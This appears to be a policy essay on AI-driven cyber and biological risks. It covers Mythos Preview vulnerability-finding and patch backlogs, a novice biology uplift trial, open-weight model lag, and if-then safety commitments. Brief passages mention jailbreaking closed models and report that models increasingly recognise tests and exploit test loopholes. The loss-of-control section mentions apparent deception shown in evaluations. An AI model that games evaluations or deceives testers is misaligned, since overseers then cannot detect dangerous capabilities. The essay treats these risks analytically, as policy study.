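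Mozilla had prepared before it had access to Mythos Preview. After Anthropic sent it a first batch of flaws in February, it built a system around an older public model to search the code, test each suspected flaw, discard duplicates and pass the rest to engineers. It could then easily replace the older model with Mythos Preview. An organisation without early access could also have done most of this work.

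Other large companies also fixed more flaws than usual. Anthropic's 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that a release by the security firm Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as normal, and that Oracle was fixing flaws several times faster than before. Epoch AI, a research group, counted the serious flaws that 21 notable organisations published. The June total was more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before the Mythos announcement. Epoch AI notes that some of that rise may reflect greater interest in looking for flaws.

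Open-source projects repaired far fewer of their flaws. The table uses Anthropic's (2026) running count of flaws its models have found in such projects. The May figures come from a copy of that count on Openwall (2026), which hosts a security mailing list.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
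| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Over those 23 weeks, Anthropic reported about 150 flaws a week and maintainers patched about 23. At that pace, they would need nearly four years to patch the flaws already reported. About 28,000 more suspected flaws had yet to be reviewed or reported.

The situation is probably somewhat better than these figures suggest. Anthropic may miss patches that maintainers release without an announcement, and maintainers had only had the newest reports for days. Anthropic also sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check, so some may be false alarms. But Anthropic counts a flaw as patched when the maintainer releases a fix, and users are not protected until they install it.

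Anthropic said in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. By then, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported. The average probably covers only those 75, in which case it understates how long patching takes. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down its reports because they could not keep up.

The money also went mainly to finding flaws. Anthropic's offer of free use was 25 times as large as its donations to open-source groups, although partners could also use the model to write patches. In June, the company said it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them. Anyone planning backwards from the last step, a user installing an update, would have noticed the shortage of maintainers early.

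### Doubts about the figures

The security writer Bruce Schneier was among the first prominent sceptics. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he called the project a "fantastic PR move", denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws, and objected that Anthropic expected people to trust figures it would not explain. AISI's tests give some support to his point about other models, since GPT-5.5 was close behind Mythos Preview within weeks, but he offered no comparison of his own.

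Anthropic had good reason to withhold details, because describing an unrepaired flaw would help attackers. It publishes a coded fingerprint of each finding so that outsiders can check later that it has not altered the details, but they still cannot judge most of the findings now.

About five months after the launch, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data about software flaws, examined the record in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). Garrity found that Anthropic reported 421 patched flaws on its dashboard but only 202 in its detailed list. Among the flaws that both Anthropic's model and the maintainers had rated, the model rated 91.5% as high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%.

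Garrity also doubted Anthropic's claim that more than 90% of the reviewed findings were real. He cited the maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, who received five reports and confirmed only one as a security flaw. Five reports are too few to estimate an error rate. The disagreement is also partly about definitions, because Anthropic counts a flaw as real even if the maintainer already knew about it or considers it unimportant. A definition that excludes such flaws is more useful to a maintainer with limited time.

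These criticisms lower the estimated number of urgent repairs, but it is still large. Even if only half of the 4,458 unpatched reports deserved attention, maintainers would need almost two years to deal with them at the pace of mid-2026.

### Whether attacks rose

The available counts of attacks end in June 2026. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) counted 495 flaws that attackers were first known to have used in the first half of the year. That was 10% more than in the previous six months and about 15% more than the 432 reported in VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation* for the first half of 2025. The number of newly published flaws rose much faster, by 45%. Attackers had used 14 of the 1,061 flaws that VulnCheck could link to AI-assisted discovery, or 1.3%, close to the rate for all flaws. Garrity concluded that the impact had been "real but modest" and the alarm overhyped.

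Other security companies described a larger change. Recorded Future counted 215 exploited flaws in the same six months, up 34% on a year earlier, according to ThreatCluster's *Surge in Exploited CVEs and Malware Activity in H1 2026* (2026). Rapid7 (2026) argued that attackers were turning flaws into working attacks too quickly for ordinary patching schedules. The totals differ so much that the companies must be using different criteria, and all of them sell protection against such attacks. But Recorded Future (2026) found that most attacks involving AI still added to existing methods rather than running autonomously, which supports Garrity's view.

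The small increase is weak evidence against the alarm because Anthropic had warned about what would happen once attackers had comparable tools. The figures stop less than three months after the announcement, before the earliest date AISI's estimate implies for an equally capable open-weight model. Both Garrity and Anthropic could have expected roughly these numbers.

The figure of 14 in 1,061 measures only how often attackers used flaws that researchers had found with AI and published. It leaves out flaws that attackers found with AI themselves, which they have no reason to disclose. Better evidence of faster attacks is the fall in the median time from a flaw's publication to its first known attack, from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. This fits Rapid7's claim, but it does not show that AI was the cause.

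### How far Y2K is a guide

Three days after Anthropic's announcement, the technology writer Anil Dash compared the situation to the Year 2000 problem. In *Y2K 2.0* (2026), he argued that organisations everywhere would again have to update their systems at once, but that this time nobody knew which systems were faulty or when the deadline was.

He is right that the missing deadline makes the problem harder. Each flaw becomes dangerous when an attacker finds it, and the owner may never learn when that happens. Releasing a patch can make it happen sooner, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed. A patch released in 2026 therefore protects those who install it but can increase the danger to those who wait, whereas a bank that repaired its date fault in 1998 did not make other banks less safe.

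Security flaws are also harder to find than date faults. Setting a computer's clock forward could reveal a date fault, but no equivalent test shows that a program has no security flaws, since a better model may find what the last one missed. Bobby Holley, Firefox's technology chief, was more hopeful, saying that flaws are finite and defenders can eventually find them all, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos*. He may be right about code that never changes, but programmers constantly add new code to Firefox. Mozilla plans to check each change as it arrives, which would help keep the number of flaws falling.

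These differences weaken the case for fix on failure, which worked for many small firms in 2000 because they could see a fault and work around it. A break-in may go unnoticed for months, and Dash expects some intruders to wait before using their access. Patching the program afterwards does not recover stolen secrets.

Dash also credited the mobilisation of experts before Y2K with preventing any real disruption, but the evidence does not fully support this, since countries that did much less had little trouble either. Antonio Russu, who runs the cyber security business at the testing company Resillion, used Y2K to warn against panic. In *Mythos, AI and the danger of responding to cyber security risk*, he compared many flaws to an open third-floor window, which few burglars can reach. He still advised companies to start looking for their weaknesses without waiting for Mythos Preview, so he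 and Dash differ more in tone than in what they recommend.

### What could wait

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned on 1 May that organisations should prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of urgent updates as AI exposed flaws that had built up over decades. It advised them to start with internet-connected systems, install updates automatically where possible and prepare to patch more often, according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming 'patch wave'*. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, expected a "forced correction" of old, insecure code in every type of software, Computer Weekly reported.

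Most of this advice concerns general defences. The most basic is an inventory of the software an organisation uses, because staff cannot update a program they don't know they have. Large organisations can take months to compile one, and an attack may begin within days of a flaw's publication. Preparing to install updates faster can take about as long, since staff need to know who approves an update, how to test it and how to reverse it if it breaks something. Neither job depends on which flaws AI will find, so organisations gain nothing by waiting to find out.

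Buying an AI scanner is less urgent than being able to fix the flaws it finds. According to Digital Watch's *UK cyber agency warns of growing vulnerability risks from Frontier AI*, the NCSC advises that finding flaws helps only if an organisation can already sort, check and repair them. A company that produces its own software should therefore build that capacity first, as Mozilla did. Most other organisations mainly need to install their suppliers' patches promptly.

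Installing a particular patch can often wait for the next regular update. Garrity's figures allow a rough estimate of how much a delay matters.

| When attackers first used the flaw | Approximate share of 495 exploited flaws |
|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 23% |
| In the next 31 days | 17% |
| Later | 60% |

The shares are approximate because the counts behind them cover slightly different sets of flaws. On these figures, an organisation that installs every patch within a month avoids about three-fifths of the attacks that exploit known flaws. Faster patching could prevent up to another sixth. About 1.4% of published flaws were known to have been exploited, so the chance that anyone would exploit a typical flaw in the month after its publication was about 1 in 400.

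Suppose installing a software fix as an emergency update costs $5,000 in staff time and lost work, while including it in the monthly round of updates costs almost nothing. If a break-in would cost $1 million, the emergency update is worthwhile when the chance of a break-in before the next round is above 1 in 200. The chance is much lower for a typical flaw on an internal system, so the fix can wait, but it may be much higher for a public website with a flaw that attackers are already exploiting elsewhere.

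The American cyber security agency, CISA, has turned this reasoning into a trigger. According to Garrity, its directive BOD 26-04 recommends patching a flaw within as little as three days if there is evidence that attackers are using it, if an attack could be automated or would do great damage, or if the affected system is exposed to the public. An organisation can follow such a rule only if it already has an inventory and a quick way to install updates. The rule would need to change if the 1.4% rose sharply, which is a reason to review it when open-weight models reach the level of Mythos Preview.

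No patching schedule helps with the 23% of exploited flaws that attackers used on or before the day of publication. Patches can also come too late for flaws that AI finds. The security firm Theori found a Linux flaw in about an hour with its own AI tool. Details of how to attack it became public while some versions of Linux still had no patch, according to eWeek's *'Patch Wave' Warning* (2026). Until a patch is available, users have to rely on measures that limit what an intruder can do, such as restricting access and disconnecting machines that do not need the internet.

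Mozilla has direct evidence that such measures work. Before Mythos Preview existed, Mozilla had changed Firefox's design to block a whole category of attack instead of fixing each instance separately. When its engineers read the logs of the AI searches, they saw that the models had tried that kind of attack many times and failed.

Some old systems can never be patched. Chichester, an NCSC official, said that everyone has some of these and that network design would have to make up for them, according to Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To "Get Ahead"*. An owner can isolate such a machine within days, but replacing it may take years, so replacement is one of the few jobs an owner should start before anybody has found a flaw in the machine.

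## How far the lessons carry to other fast-moving AI threats

Researchers can count software flaws, patches and attacks, so they had evidence to debate within months of Anthropic's announcement. Far less can be counted for most other AI threats. Biological misuse, in which AI helps someone with little training make a dangerous virus or other biological weapon, may be the hardest to plan for.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the kind of safety policy that AI companies now publish, explains the fear in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Only a small percentage of people have the expertise to make such a weapon, and very few of them want to. An AI model that could replace a human expert would give that expertise to anyone with access. In 2024, he thought even the best models were not close to this.

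### A trial with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested directly whether AI helps novices. The study recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had almost no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in summer 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that model how a laboratory builds a virus from its genetic sequence. A randomly chosen half could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other half had only the internet.

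The main measure was whether a participant finished the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) did so, and the difference was not significant. But the AI group did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and 69% of its members succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the other group. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

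The trial was too small, given how few participants succeeded. Its designers had expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they found, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Suppose an official initially thought it equally likely that AI doubled the odds or made no difference. A non-significant result would occur 64% of the time if AI doubled the odds and about 95% of the time if it made no difference, so the official should lower the probability of a doubling only from 50% to about 40%. The same calculation for a tripling gives about 22%. The trial is fairly good evidence that mid-2025 models did not give novices a very large advantage, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

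The study's conditions could have biased the result in either direction. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. But 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for the model to examine, and more experienced users might have got better advice. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

During the trial, participants received two newer models, GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the last session. The results came out on 18 February 2026, nearly eight months after the first session. By then, OpenAI had released GPT-5.2 and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model released in January 2026, scores slightly higher on Epoch AI's measure of general capability than o3, one of the strongest models participants had at the start. So before the results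 were public, anyone could download a model roughly as capable as those tested, although general scores are only a rough guide to skill in biology.

The laboratory work took only eight weeks, and most of the delay came afterwards. If researchers kept a laboratory, an approved protocol and a list of volunteers ready, and published within a month, they could report on a new model about three months after its release. Each trial would also add to the same baseline of how novices perform without AI.

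Repeating the trial matters because AI may be learning to teach the skills that novices lacked. The models mostly described manual techniques that YouTube could show. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best score on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly rose from 28% to 80% in ten months. Assembling furniture is very different from growing cells, but both depend on recognising from a picture what has gone wrong.

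### How much warning the lag gives

The safeguards on a closed model protect people only until an equally capable open-weight model is available. Epoch AI has estimated how long that takes. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The delay averaged four months, or six if the open-weight model had to have the higher score outright. Epoch AI's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

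The true delay is probably longer. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public tests. It also notes that leading companies sometimes withhold their best models. *How Far Behind Are Open Models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would put it closer to eight months. The delay of six or seven months that Epoch AI found for cyber skills in October 2026 falls between these figures.

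An attacker with an open-weight model still needs time to make a weapon. Karnofsky's hypothetical attacker has a college education, about $50,000 and six months. Adding those six months to the four-month lag gives ten months between the first demonstration of a dangerous capability and an attack. A cautious planner would count on only the four months, since some attackers may already have a laboratory.

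The table compares both figures with some lead times. Where the report of an actual case gives no lead time, the table uses an assumed one. In DNA order screening, firms that make DNA for customers check each order for sequences from dangerous organisms.

| Measure, started at the first demonstration | Lead time | With 4 months' warning | With 10 months' warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tighter checks at firms that already screen DNA orders | 2 months (assumed) | 2 months early | 8 months early |
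| A larger stock of antiviral drugs | 6 months (Britain, 2009) | 2 months late | 4 months early |
| A trial of novices, up to publication | 8 months (the 2025 trial) | 4 months late | 2 months early |
| A law making every DNA supplier screen its orders | 24 months (assumed) | 20 months late | 14 months late |
| A vaccine against many influenza strains | 10 years (assumed) | Over 9 years late | Over 9 years late |

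Only measures that extend something already in place can safely wait for a demonstration. On these figures, a government that wants a screening law in force has to start at least 14 months before any model shows the dangerous capability, so it would have to act on a forecast or on an earlier, less alarming sign.

The lag may be even shorter than four months. Users can sometimes jailbreak a closed model, tricking it into ignoring its restrictions, so an attacker may not have to wait for an open-weight equivalent. Some specialised tools for biological research are already open. According to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary by a British research institute, 23% of the best-performing tools have high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those, or about one in seven of the best tools, are fully open. Only 3% of the 375 tools surveyed have any safeguards. These tools mostly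 serve people who already have some expertise, but there is no lag in which to prepare for misuse by those people.

The table omits matched vaccines because nobody can start making one until the pathogen exists. A year's warning of biological misuse from an AI test would shorten a vaccine wait like the 38 weeks in 2009 only if governments used the year to prepare factories and contracts.

The defences that would help during the wait for a vaccine, such as disease monitoring and stored masks, also work against natural pandemics. Suppose they cost $2 billion a year and would cut the loss from a pandemic like Covid-19 by 1%. Karnofsky cites an estimate that the world lost $13.8 trillion of output to Covid-19, so the saving would be $138 billion. The spending is then worthwhile if the yearly chance of such a pandemic is above about one in 70. Governments could reasonably believe that the chance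 of a natural pandemic alone is that high, so they do not need to settle the argument over AI before spending the money.

### If-then commitments

Evidence about AI does matter for expensive or restrictive measures. For these, Karnofsky proposes if-then commitments, under which a model with a certain capability must have certain protections in place, and the developer will delay the model until they are. He calls the capability that triggers this requirement a tripwire.

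His main example covers biological and chemical weapons. The tripwire is a model that can advise his hypothetical attacker well enough to give a substantial chance of success, such as more than 10%. A developer whose model reaches it may release the model only in a form that reliably keeps a determined attacker from getting the advice. The developer must also store the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal them. If it cannot do both, it should stop releasing or even storing such models until it can.

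Karnofsky saw this as a compromise between people who expect the danger soon and people who don't expect it at all. Both can agree to the same rule, because those who think the danger is remote expect the rule to require little of them beyond testing.

The capability is hard to measure. The ideal experiment would have novices try to make a real weapon, which nobody can allow. Laboratory trials with harmless substitutes, like the one in 2025, are slow and expensive, so developers mostly use quick tests that are easier than the real task, such as answering questions about biology. A model that fails an easy test is probably far from the tripwire, but a pass is much less informative, because the model may still be unable to guide a person through months of laboratory work. Karnofsky proposes acting while the model still seems some way short of the tripwire.

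He did not expect voluntary promises to stop companies from racing towards large profits, and thought that regulation would eventually have to replace them. He suggested that, until then, companies include an escape clause that would let them abandon the commitment if a competitor that ignored such rules was close to building a more capable model.

### Whether the triggers held

The triggers led companies to add safeguards in 2025. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts, that several companies released new models that year with extra protections because tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices making biological weapons. This was a sound decision given what was known at the time, since the restrictions were a small burden compared with a possible epidemic and the companies could relax them later. The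 laboratory trial suggested that the help available in mid-2025 was modest, but it appeared too late to guide those releases.

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, defined a series of AI Safety Levels, each with its own protections. It also required the company to temporarily stop training more powerful models if it could not keep up with its own safety procedures, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that requirement. Firstpost reported that Anthropic told Business Insider it would no longer abide by the commitment, citing heightened competition and a lack of effective regulation. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would not pause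 if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes the main justification as a collective action problem. The risk of catastrophe depends on what every leading developer does, so a company that stops alone would fall behind without removing the danger. The argument has some force, since OpenAI had a model close to Mythos Preview in cyber skills within weeks, and a pause by Anthropic alone might have gained the world very little time.

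But the same argument was available in 2023. One participant in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on LessWrong, objected that the earlier policy read as unconditional, and that Anthropic could have written the condition into it from the start. The criticism is fair, because other companies and governments may plan around a promise before its owner withdraws it, whereas a stated exception lets them know in advance when they cannot rely on the promise. Anthropic has also kept changing the policy, and lists three further versions between April and the end of May 2026.

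Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, gave Anthropic's policy a mixed verdict in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Anthropic had implemented its third level of safeguards as promised, and its example had prompted OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar frameworks. State laws in California and New York had since adopted the idea. But the policy had produced no consensus on how dangerous the models were, especially in biology, and the company had changed some requirements when they became inconvenient. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now relies on published risk reports and a safety roadmap, with provisions for external review. These let outsiders examine the company's reasoning but do not commit it to a response in advance.

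OpenAI's case concerned cyber attacks. In 2024, its framework allowed further development only of models rated "high" or lower after safeguards were taken into account. The level above was "critical". On 7 August 2026, according to Reuters, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level, and it paused internal work on the model that did not meet its strengthened controls. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it named Astra its first model at the Critical cyber level. Two days later, it began releasing the model to selected customers. Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities.

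This trigger worked in part. OpenAI named the threshold, announced that a model had crossed it and restricted the model in response. But OpenAI still released the model, and decided for itself which restrictions were enough. A reader who took "critical" to mean that development would stop would have been misled.

In all three cases, companies kept to the responses that let them keep selling their models. Anthropic dropped the only promise that would have made a company lose its competitive position. The 2009 vaccine contracts had the opposite weakness, since Britain had agreed to pay for a response but the trigger came too late.

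The tests behind the triggers are also becoming less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish between tests and real use, and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous capability could go undetected before release. The Thames planners don't have this problem, because a tide gauge gives the same reading whether or not anyone relies on it.

### Arguments about waiting for evidence

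Governments face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma", because AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks arrives slowly. A government that acts too early may lock in rules that do not work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Their review deliberately recommends no policy.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk based on his work with Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold over decades, because a new technology changes little until organisations redesign their work around it, which is slow. A review in the legal journal Jotwell infers that rules written now against the catastrophic harms of very advanced AI would be premature and would probably aim at the wrong targets. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on LessWrong, accepts that adoption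 is slow in many fields but argues that the normal-technology view understates how much AI may change human life.

The argument that organisations adopt AI slowly applies well to jobs but much less to weapons, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. An attacker does not have to persuade an organisation to change how it works. For misuse, Kapoor and Narayanan rely instead on resilience, which is a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, and consists mostly of general defences.

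They argue against restricting AI models. Restrictions based on harms that have not yet happened need strong justification, because they also burden companies and users who have done nothing wrong. Nuclear controls could work because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, while the methods for building AI systems are widely known. If the gap between the best models and publicly available ones is at most a few months, limits on access can keep dangerous models out of reach only for that long. Longer delays would require ever more intrusive controls, such as licences for each release. They point out that the United States once restricted encryption software on the ground that it would help criminals, but later abandoned the restrictions, and that encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

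For biology, they recommend better screening of DNA orders, tracking dangerous materials, and paying trusted experts to look for gaps. These measures would help against any attacker, with or without AI. They were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI is abnormal because it can develop dangerous abilities that even its developers did not expect. His objection supports restricting some models, but it also supports general defences, which do not depend on knowing which ability will emerge.

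The weakness in the case for resilience is that it takes time to build. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that governments have invested little in it, partly because it requires many agencies to legislate, spend money and cooperate. If a dangerous capability becomes public within months, a two-year programme will be late unless it starts beforehand. Their own estimate of the gap is therefore a reason to start building resilience before there is firm evidence of harm. They seem to accept this, since they call for investment now and allow that restricting access may help in the short run.

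In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its spread an adaptation buffer. She argues that the best model keeps getting more expensive to build, while any fixed level of ability quickly gets cheaper to reproduce. A terrorist needs only the fixed level, so trying to keep it from everyone indefinitely would fail. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had argued similarly that controlling which systems exist becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows.

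Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Companies can delay open releases of new capabilities, and researchers can forecast dangerous capabilities earlier. In the table above, an extra two months of delay would let a larger antiviral stock arrive on time even with the shorter warning. An earlier forecast could help much more, by adding a year or more. When she wrote the essay in 2025, Toner believed the forecast for models able to help novices make known pathogens was already clear enough that work on defences should start.

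The measures she listed, such as DNA screening, disease monitoring and drugs that work against many viruses, take a long time to put in place and have uses beyond AI. Even if she was too early, as the laboratory trial might suggest, starting them a few years before the threat would waste little, unlike banning open-weight models that early.

Some of Toner's readers asked why governments should not slow AI development itself, which would lengthen every buffer at once. Toner supports short, targeted delays. Slowing the whole field would require competing companies and countries to agree, and Anthropic's experience suggests how hard that is. Another reader worried that a society that chose adaptation might be unable to change course later. Toner herself cautions that AI may progress so fast, with several threats arriving together, that no buffer is long enough.

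A ban on releasing dangerous open-weight models is more like giving the 1976 vaccine than making it, because its side effects fall on people who are not at fault. Governments could prepare such a ban without using it, by drafting the legal powers, choosing the tests that would bring them into force and setting a date for them to expire. Preparing the rules would be cheap and would leave less to negotiate in the few months after a demonstration.

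### Using AI to build defences faster

AI may also shorten the time needed to prepare defences. Some people argue that defenders with the newest model can always stay ahead of attackers with an older one, for example by designing a vaccine against a virus that the older model helped to engineer. Toner thinks this can work to some extent in some cases. A reader of her essay replied that defenders have to prepare to use such help.

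Software gives some support to the optimists. Kapoor and Narayanan describe automated tools that have found software flaws at superhuman scale for years. Attackers could use them too, but they became mainly defensive, partly because defenders had better access to their own systems. Defenders have fewer such advantages in biology. A software company can copy a patch to a million users at almost no cost, but vaccinating a million people means manufacturing and injecting a million doses.

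The first batch of the 2009 vaccine took 15 weeks, about nine of which went to the steps before manufacturers could grow the vaccine. If AI design and newer vaccine methods cut those nine weeks to one, the first batch would arrive after seven weeks. But protecting most of the population would still take about 30 weeks instead of 38, because mass production, filling and delivery would take as long as before. A shortage of maintainers limited Project Glasswing in a similar way.

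Governments that expect AI to speed up vaccine design should spend more on factories, filling lines and contracts with doctors, because the remaining delay would be in making and giving the vaccines.

### Fraud and loss of control

Biological misuse could cause a single catastrophe, but some AI threats build up through many small harms. Bengio and colleagues report that criminals already use AI-generated content for scams, fraud and blackmail, although systematic data on how often they do so remain limited. Karnofsky thinks that if-then commitments suit such threats poorly and that noticing and reacting may work better. Waiting is less dangerous here, because each fraud provides evidence about the method before most people have encountered it. But waiting is useful only if somebody counts the frauds and banks can change their checks quickly.

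Loss of control, in which AI systems pursue aims that people cannot correct, is at the other extreme. Toner excludes it from her argument because people have long experience with criminals who have better tools, but none with machines more capable than themselves. A late response may be impossible, so a trigger would have to come well before the harm. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a proposal on LessWrong, argues that a trigger written in 2020 would already have been met, since models have shown what looks like deception in tests. It recommends that companies act as though they had made that commitment and pause.

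The proposal is right that people may raise the threshold each time a model reaches it. But it is easy to word an imagined commitment from 2020 so that it supports a pause today, and deception in a contrived test may be a poor sign of danger in ordinary use. A better safeguard is to publish the threshold with the reasons for it, and to require anyone who raises it to explain which reasons have changed. Developers can limit what an AI system can reach, such as by cutting it off from the internet and other machines during tests, before they agree on a threshold, because these limits do not depend on choosing the right one.
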